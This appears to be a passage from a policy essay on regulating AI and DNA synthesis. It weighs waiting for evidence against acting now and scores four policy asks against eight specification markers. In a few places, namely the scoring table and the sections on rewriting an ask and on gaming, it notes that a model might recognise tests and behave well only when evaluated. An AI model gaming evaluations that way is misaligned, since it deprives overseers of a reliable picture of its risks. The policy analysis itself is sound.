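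*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that another problem is AI researchers' lack of an established process for reaching a consensus. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, create one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists try to reach agreement by discussion and, where they can't, describe the uncertainty in standard terms. This would help officials distinguish a real scientific dispute from one that an industry has exaggerated. But the IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years, which is far too slow for AI, and Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding. His suggestion of small pilots is more promising, especially for narrow questions such as what would count as credible evidence that a model helps people make weapons.

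### What another year of evidence is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. A legislature is considering an expensive rule for AI models, and there is a 20% chance that the danger it addresses is real.

If the danger is real, the rule is worth its cost, and each year without it carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of damage. So the expected cost of a year's delay is $5 billion. If the danger isn't real, the rule wastes $2 billion a year for the five years it takes legislators to repeal it, or $10 billion in total.

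The legislature can adopt the rule now or wait a year. There is a 30% chance that evidence from that year will settle whether the danger is real. If it doesn't, the legislature adopts the rule anyway.

Adopting the rule now has an expected cost of 0.8 × $10 billion = $8 billion. Waiting costs 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion for the delay, plus 0.8 × 0.7 × $10 billion = $5.6 billion for the chance of adopting a useless rule a year later, for a total of $6.6 billion. Waiting is better because the year of evidence reduces the expected cost of adopting a useless rule by $2.4 billion, which is more than the $1 billion expected cost of the delay.

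| Change to the example | Adopt now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.0 billion | $6.6 billion | Wait |
| Legislators repeal a useless rule after one year | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion | Adopt now |
| The evidence has only a 10% chance of settling the question | $8.0 billion | $8.2 billion | Adopt now, narrowly |
| The danger has a 40% chance of being real | $6.0 billion | $6.2 billion | Adopt now, narrowly |
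| The yearly chance of disaster is 3% | $8.0 billion | $8.6 billion | Adopt now |

Any of these inputs can change the answer, but some are more uncertain than others. Informed people could easily disagree tenfold about the yearly chance of disaster. If that chance were 10%, waiting would cost $15.6 billion, nearly twice as much as acting. Better drafting can affect how long a useless rule lasts and how much legislators learn in a year, but not the chance of disaster.

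The example also leaves out Collingridge's point that control gets harder over time. Waiting might close the policy window and make the rule impossible to pass for another ten years. If the chance of that were about one in three or higher, waiting would no longer be the better choice.

### Rules that generate evidence

Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53's disclosure duties are meant to ease the evidence dilemma by informing later policies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) first outlined this "trust but verify" approach.

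In the example, suppose reporting duties cost companies $0.2 billion and double the chance of settling the question, to 60%. Adopting those duties and waiting a year on the expensive rule would cost $0.2 billion + $1 billion + $3.2 billion = $4.4 billion, less than either original choice.

Disclosure requirements help only if the reports are informative. If every company describes different tests in different terms, officials could collect hundreds of pages and still not have an answer. Legislators should therefore state which question the evidence should answer, such as whether models give beginners substantial help with a weapon, and require comparable results. They also need to set a date for deciding on the stricter rule and assign someone to analyse the reports. SB 53 requires disclosure but doesn't tie it to a later decision on a stricter rule.

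### If-then commitments

Under a typical if-then commitment for AI, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, helped popularise the term in 2024. The main attraction is that people who disagree about when or whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Participants in the RAND workshop in Paris thought such thresholds could be useful even where nobody can calculate the full risk.

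The US National Academies recommended an if-then strategy for AI and biology in 2025. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) quotes the strategy's examples and praises it as an alternative to blanket restrictions. If researchers find clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, officials should evaluate whether AI models can predict or design more harmful viruses. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, they should assess the risk of weapons. These triggers are fairly concrete, but nearly all the responses are to watch or assess. By the time a model can reliably design a working virus, officials should know whom they will restrict and under what legal authority.

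Drafters also have to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive, which is likely to happen often. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes some schemes in which new evidence of risk triggers safeguards, and others in which developers must provide evidence of safety before release. A developer could release a model with an ambiguous result under the first approach but not under the second. In 2025, several developers took the cautious approach and added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a law left this choice open, a less careful company could get similar results and release its model without those safeguards.

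### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This fits Collingridge's advice because it limits how long a mistake can last. In the example, reducing the life of a useless rule from five years to one made acting now the better choice.

But an end date provides no evidence of whether the rule worked. The 1994 US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired after ten years because Congress did not renew it. A useful AI rule could lapse in the same way because legislators were busy or divided. Companies may also delay investing in compliance if they expect a rule to lapse, a problem the 2024 DNA framework faced too.

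A sunset clause therefore needs a funded, independent evaluation, due early enough for legislators to use it. It should also state what happens to ongoing duties, such as keeping records, if the law lapses. For AI, it may be better to put the end date on a number in the law, such as a compute threshold, than on the whole law. The threshold could expire after two years unless the regulator justified keeping it or set a new one. The old threshold would still apply for a short grace period, so that nobody escaped the duty because of an administrative delay.

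The biologists' pause on recombinant DNA experiments ended with a decision at Asilomar rather than on a fixed date. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this as a success, but admits that the scientists may just have been lucky. A harmless outcome doesn't show that their assessment was right.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later, an approach they call "radical optionality". Their proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure channels for sharing information with allies, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the ability to test models before release. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear most of the cost. This is plausible for hiring experts, but less so for the mandatory testing they also mention.

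One argument for asking early is that if AI could soon transform society, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth its cost. This argument is too broad to help a government with a limited budget choose between new offices, because it would justify almost any of them.

Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, is more selective. He looks for measures that would help in many futures and is confident in only a few. One is a joint committee of Congress, perhaps limited to two years, with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena AI companies. Another is a registry of powerful AI chips that records where they are and who owns them. He is less confident about export controls because he can't tell whether they would make an agreement with China more or less likely.

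Marsh concedes that more expertise in government could lead to bad regulation or help the executive branch concentrate power, but considers this a minor drawback. The Fable shutdown, which officials ordered without public criteria, suggests these risks deserve more weight.

A request for capacity should therefore include limits on the new powers as well as a budget. Marsh's registry would need a minimum chip performance, a penalty for failing to report, and rules on who may see the data. His committee would need a list of questions to answer within its two years. Without such details, a legislature could satisfy a request to "build capacity" by opening a small office with no right to see the models it is supposed to understand.

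## Markers of a well-specified ask

A legislature needs a way to tell whether a proposal is detailed enough, or it may pass an empty rule. Political scientists, regulators and judges have published criteria that help, though they did not write them for pathogens or AI models.

### What specialists, regulators and judges look for

Kingdon, who described policy windows, also studied how proposals survive the years before a window opens. Specialists circulate, criticise and recombine ideas in what he called the "policy primeval soup". According to Cochrane's training handout *Political analysis*, proposals get serious consideration if they are technically feasible, fit the dominant values and national mood, and seem acceptable given the budget limits and opposition they will probably face. The process is slow, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that most windows close before anyone can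 use them.

These conditions are too loose to use as tests. DNA screening was technically feasible in 2010, in that companies were doing it, but nobody had published a measure of how well it worked.

In 1995 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published ten questions for regulators after comparing 15 checklists from ten countries and the European Commission. The questions include whether officials have defined the problem correctly, whether regulation is the best response, whether the benefits justify the costs, whether the people who must follow the rule will understand it, and how the government will get them to comply. The OECD also said officials should base their estimates of the benefits on "a realistic assessment of government effectiveness", rather than assume a perfect regulator. It admitted that countries with such checklists had generally applied them poorly, because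 officials disliked the discipline and governments didn't pay for the necessary staff.

Practice has since improved. Almost two-thirds of OECD members now systematically compare a proposed rule with non-regulatory alternatives, according to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*. The OECD also advises that an impact assessment need not always be a full cost-benefit analysis, which helps when nobody knows how likely the disaster is.

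US agencies should regulate only if a statute requires it, if they need to interpret a statute, or if there is a "compelling public need", according to the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). They should also consider not regulating. The government revised Circular A-4, its main manual for weighing costs and benefits, in November 2023 and abandoned the revision in February 2025 (*Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, 2025). The order that restored the 2003 version (White House, 2025) also contains a "ten-for-one rule", under which an agency that wants a new regulation must find ten to eliminate.

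The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes an October 2025 memo that makes rules easier to repeal. The memo cuts the White House's review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and lets agencies leave some benefits of deregulation unquantified, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". Anyone asking the federal government for a new duty should therefore provide cost figures.

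American courts can also strike down a law that is too vague to follow. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains that a criminal law must tell ordinary people what it prohibits and give the authorities minimum guidance on enforcing it. Courts rarely strike down a law for vagueness, and they tolerate more imprecision when the penalties are civil, as they are in the state laws on frontier models.

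A law prohibited distributing substances "substantially similar" to controlled drugs, and a court found it too vague to apply to defendants in a case where scientists disagreed about whether the substance fit that description. A rule against AI models that give "substantial help" with a weapon could have a similar problem, since experts don't agree on how evaluations should measure the help.

Better drafting can prevent some of these failures. The Supreme Court struck down a requirement to show police "credible and reliable" identification, but might have upheld it if it had listed acceptable documents. A clear purpose can also narrow vague wording. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court upheld a ban on any "noise or diversion" that would disrupt a public school, because the aim of protecting lessons limited what the ban could mean, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

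### Eight tests

The following markers turn these criteria into questions with a yes-or-no answer.

1. The ask names the step it blocks. Can a supporter finish the sentence "someone about to cause this harm can no longer..." with one specific action?
2. Two strangers would apply the trigger alike. If two qualified people who have never met sort the same ten cases, do they agree on at least nine?
3. The test has known error rates. Has someone published how often it misses dangerous cases and how often it flags harmless ones, using cases with known answers?
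4. A named body can check compliance. Does it have the legal power, staff and money, or does the ask provide them?
5. Some firms already comply at a known cost. Can supporters name two of them and give a price?
6. A breach has a consequence. Can a covered party work out what it would lose by breaking the rule?
7. A revision rule exists. Can a named body change the numbers and lists in either direction without a new statute?
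8. The text survives its opponents' best counterexamples. Does it already deal with the three strongest that critics have published?

The cut-offs of nine cases and three counterexamples are arbitrary, but without them the answer would too often be "more or less".

The markers on error rates and existing compliance are based on Kingdon's idea of technical feasibility, and the one on counterexamples is based on his point about future opposition. The markers on the blocked step, the checking body and the consequence are based on the OECD's questions about defining the problem and achieving compliance. Similarly, according to an opinion piece in The Scientist, a DNA screening regulation without audits or consequences is really a voluntary guideline. No marker covers values or the national mood, because an ask can be well specified and still be unpopular.

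The trigger marker comes from the vagueness cases, and a text that looks precise can still fail it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework required suppliers to look for "Best Matches" to regulated agents but let them use any software to find them. All six tools in NIST's study gave the right answer on 92% of the fragments, so any two would have agreed at least that often. The framework's trigger passes only narrowly, even on fragments that NIST had chosen to be clear cases.

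Revisions also need fair notice. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the broadcasters after the regulator announced that a single swear word could be indecent, then applied the new standard to programmes that had already aired. An agency that adds a sequence of concern or lowers a compute threshold should therefore tell covered parties before it penalises anyone under the new version.

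### Scoring the four asks

Each score in the table is for the strongest version of that ask in force in December 2026. The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

| Marker | Dual-use oversight (US policy, July 2026) | Synthesis screening (US policy, November 2026) | Compute threshold (EU, 10²⁵ FLOP) | Evaluation mandate (EU, Article 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
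| Blocked step | Yes. Funding stops before the experiment | Yes. The buyer doesn't get the DNA | No. The threshold sorts models and blocks nothing by itself | No. A bad result doesn't automatically stop anything |
| Trigger | No. Scientists must forecast a "non-trivial" chance | Yes. The buyer's funding and the order's length are facts | Yes. Officials can calculate it from training records | Yes. It relies mainly on the compute threshold |
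| Error rates | No. Nobody knows how many risky projects reviewers miss | Yes, for known sequences | No. There is no agreed measure of danger to compare it with | No. A model may recognise the test |
| Checking body | No. The review body was probably not running yet | No. NIST has the job but no assured money | Yes. The Commission can demand records, and checking them takes few people | No. The Commission has the power, but evaluators are scarce |
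| Existing compliance | No. Universities review such work, but the cost in lost research is unknown | Yes. Large suppliers screen, and a human customer check costs about $14 | Yes. Developers already have to budget their compute | No. Leading developers test, but nobody can price an adequate test |
| Consequence | Yes. Up to five years without federal funding | Yes. Much the same | Yes. Fines of up to 3% of turnover | Yes. The same |
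| Revision rule | Yes. The White House science office can revise it | Yes. NIST maintains the list | Yes. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold | Yes. The details are in a code of practice, not the statute |
| Counterexamples | No. Private laboratories | No. Short fragments, private buyers and old machines | Yes. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and developers can argue that one above it is harmless | No. A model that behaves well only when tested |
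| Total | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

A stricter scorer might not give DNA screening the trigger mark until NIST publishes its list of sequences. Both American policies might pass on the checking body under more generous scoring, since each names a body that could be working by late 2027.

The compute threshold's total score is misleadingly high because the threshold, though easy to apply and well drafted, fails both markers that would connect it to a harm. This fits Heim's view that compute should be used only to select models for a closer look. The usual American version would score lower, because California's officials can't inspect a developer's records and the state's law has no clause covering a cheap distilled model.

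Knowing which markers an ask fails is more informative than knowing how many it fails. A legislator can add a missing penalty in an afternoon, but determining a missing error rate may take years of research.

### Rewriting a vague ask

In one 2023 survey, 98% of experts agreed with a statement very similar to "dangerous AI models should be tested before release." Turning that idea into a policy ask means choosing one danger, because a test for help with weapons is very different from a test for deception. Help with biological weapons is easier to test for, because a model could pass a deception test by recognising it and behaving honestly, but recognising a test doesn't help a model answer a hard question.

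An official may then ask why the rule should apply to AI models at all. ITIF, a think tank sceptical of most AI regulation, sorts 28 concerns about AI in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* and finds that only four call for AI-specific regulation. It lists the risk of AI making bioweapons easier to build among six that call for general regulation. Supporters could reply that DNA screening, the obvious general rule, doesn't yet bind private buyers and wouldn't stop someone who started with a live pathogen. That is a good answer for now, but it would be weaker if Congress extended screening to everyone.

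The table gives a possible draft. CAISI is the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Part | Draft | Can anyone fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | A beginner uses a model's advice to make a known pathogen. The rule blocks that advice for users whose identity nobody has checked | Yes |
| Covered party | Any developer that offers a general-purpose model to people in the United States | Yes |
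| Trigger | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, counted as the EU counts it, or designation by the Commerce Department | Yes |
| Duty | Before release, let CAISI test the model on a fixed set of biology questions with its safety filters off. If it scores above the pass mark, keep strong biological safeguards, or show in a controlled trial that it gives beginners little help | Only partly. Nobody can yet define the pass mark, "strong" or "little" |
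| Verification | CAISI runs the questions itself and tries to get past the safeguards | Partly. Congress can grant the power, but the error rates are unknown |
| Consequence | $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for later ones, as in New York, with no public access until the safeguards work | Yes |
| Cost | Developers pay for CAISI's tests. Some biologists lose harmless answers | No, apart from a rough guess at CAISI's workload |
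| Revision rule | Commerce reviews the threshold, questions and pass mark every year, and can change each in either direction with 60 days' notice | Yes |

The pass mark is the hardest gap to fill. Legislators could set it at a typical expert's score, but nobody knows what score on written questions makes a beginner more likely to succeed in a laboratory. Finding out would take trials of several models with different scores. If each group needed about 350 people, as the calculation for the Active Site trial suggested, testing three models against one internet-only group would take about 1,400 people, compared with the 153 who took part in that trial.

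"Strong" safeguards could mean that skilled testers fail to find a general way around them in, say, 100 hours. This can be measured, but nobody knows whether 100 hours is enough. How much help counts as "little" is partly a political question. Researchers can estimate how much a model raises a beginner's chance of success, but legislators have to decide how large an increase to accept, for example whether to allow a rise of a fifth but not a doubling.

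CAISI's workload is easier to estimate. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 37 new models a year above 10²⁵ FLOP between April 2025 and the end of 2028. If each model took one team two weeks, CAISI would need about two full-time teams. The number would grow over time, although some of the models would never go on sale in the United States.

The draft passes five markers if Congress funds CAISI. It fails on error rates and known cost, and open release is a serious counterexample. Users can remove a model's safeguards once its developer publishes the parameters, so the draft would in effect ban open release of any model above the pass mark that had not earned the trial exemption. Supporters may think this ban is right, but they should state it in the text because opponents will notice it.

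### Do the markers predict anything?

Governments have often adopted asks that fail these tests. President Biden's 2023 order set a compute threshold that no model on the market had reached, so nobody could have known the threshold's error rates. The P3CO review of risky pathogen research began in 2017 with a trigger that HHS never defined. In June 2026 the White House set up a review of AI models before writing the benchmark.

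DNA screening shows the opposite pattern. HHS published its draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, in November 2009. By then the blocked step was clear, the trigger was fairly precise and several companies were already screening. The first binding rule with outside checks came seventeen years later. Missing details explain only part of the delay. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a pandemic-preparedness package in 2023 included a Senate bill with screening requirements. Congress has still not passed a screening law.

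Politics also accounts for much of the recent progress. Hopkins attributes the momentum behind DNA screening to industry support, biosecurity incidents and security concerns shared by both parties. Of these, only industry support is closely related to the markers, because companies that already comply have less to fear from a mandate.

Kingdon's theory doesn't fill the gap. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write that he developed it to explain what gets onto the agenda, and that other researchers later extended it to decisions and implementation. They also report complaints that people who apply the theory define its main concepts inconsistently. Signé's *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats why some policies fail after reaching the agenda as a separate question.

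The markers are a poor guide to what a government will adopt. Even a strong correlation between the markers and adoption would be hard to interpret, because the body that checks compliance often gets its staff and money only after an ask is adopted. This makes successful asks look better specified in hindsight.

There is more reason to think the markers predict whether a rule will work. Because P3CO didn't define its trigger, HHS couldn't tell how many proposals it should have seen. Nearly all the suppliers in the 1918 influenza test shipped fragments at a time when no outside body routinely checked them. Officials recalled Fable without agreed criteria for how serious a weakness had to be to justify a recall. But the markers come partly from studying failures like these, so the same failures can't independently confirm them.

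The November 2026 screening policy will be a fairer test. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic red-team tests by 2030, while DNA stays cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers. The marker on checking bodies would gain support if suppliers that NIST checks do much better than unchecked suppliers, but it matters less than it seems to if both groups do equally well.

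A rule can also work as written and still cover the wrong activity. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA had a clear trigger and a real penalty, but whether an experiment uses recombinant DNA is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. The blocked-step marker reduces this risk somewhat, because supporters have to explain which harmful act the rule prevents.

### Gaming

When a rule is precise, people know exactly how to avoid it. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could cut it by 5%, lose almost no capability and fall below the usual American threshold. 王 reports that Esvelt raised a similar objection to the 50-nucleotide minimum.

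Vague rules allow a different kind of gaming. ITIF complains that companies can simply claim to take "reasonable security measures" when they don't publish what those measures are, and calls the result "regulation by buzzword". Evasion of a numerical threshold is easier to detect. If a dozen models appeared just below 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator with access to the training records would notice and could lower the threshold. Nobody could detect a similar cluster just below "reasonable", because the term doesn't set a measurable limit.

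A law can also set a numerical threshold and ban deliberate evasion of it. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A similar clause could cover split DNA orders and training runs that a developer divides on paper. Courts would probably accept this, since the Supreme Court has said it is not unfair for people who deliberately go close to a line to bear the risk of crossing it. Requiring proof of intent would protect a laboratory that ordered short fragments for ordinary reasons.

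Tests need different protection, because a developer can train a model on the questions. Regulators should publish the standard but keep the questions secret, much as NIST can announce that it will place fake orders without revealing which ones are fake. Secrecy won't help if a model can detect whenever it is being tested.

### Coalitions

Campaigners may fear that details will drive away allies. Almost anyone can support "risk management" for AI, because it isn't clear what it would forbid. Once an ask includes a threshold and a fine, some supporters will find they disagree.

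The June 2026 letter on DNA screening is encouraging evidence that a fairly specific ask can attract a broad coalition. The Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) quotes Ben Brooks, a signatory, as writing that the letter brought together "some unusual bedfellows". But the letter left out the details most likely to divide people, namely the screening length, independent verification and the penalty. Including them might not have lost many signatures, since the Washington Examiner article on universal screening describes executive actions, bills and industry standards as converging on a minimum of 50 nucleotides, independent verification in place of paperwork, and information-sharing to catch split orders.

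California's SB 1047 is a less encouraging case, since its duties united much of the AI industry against it. But many of those opponents objected to any regulation of how companies develop models, so a vaguer bill would probably have won them over only if it had required very little. Supporters who will split over a number should find out during drafting, when they can still change the number or drop the clause, because officials may make that choice for them if the split emerges during a crisis.

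A specific ask also lets campaigners see how much they have won. In July 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for the DNA purchasing rule to bind whole institutions as well as individual grant holders, and to cover federal research beyond the life sciences, such as biomanufacturing. The November 2026 policy partly meets the first request, because one researcher's violation can count against the entire institution. It does not meet the second, because it still applies only to life-science funding.
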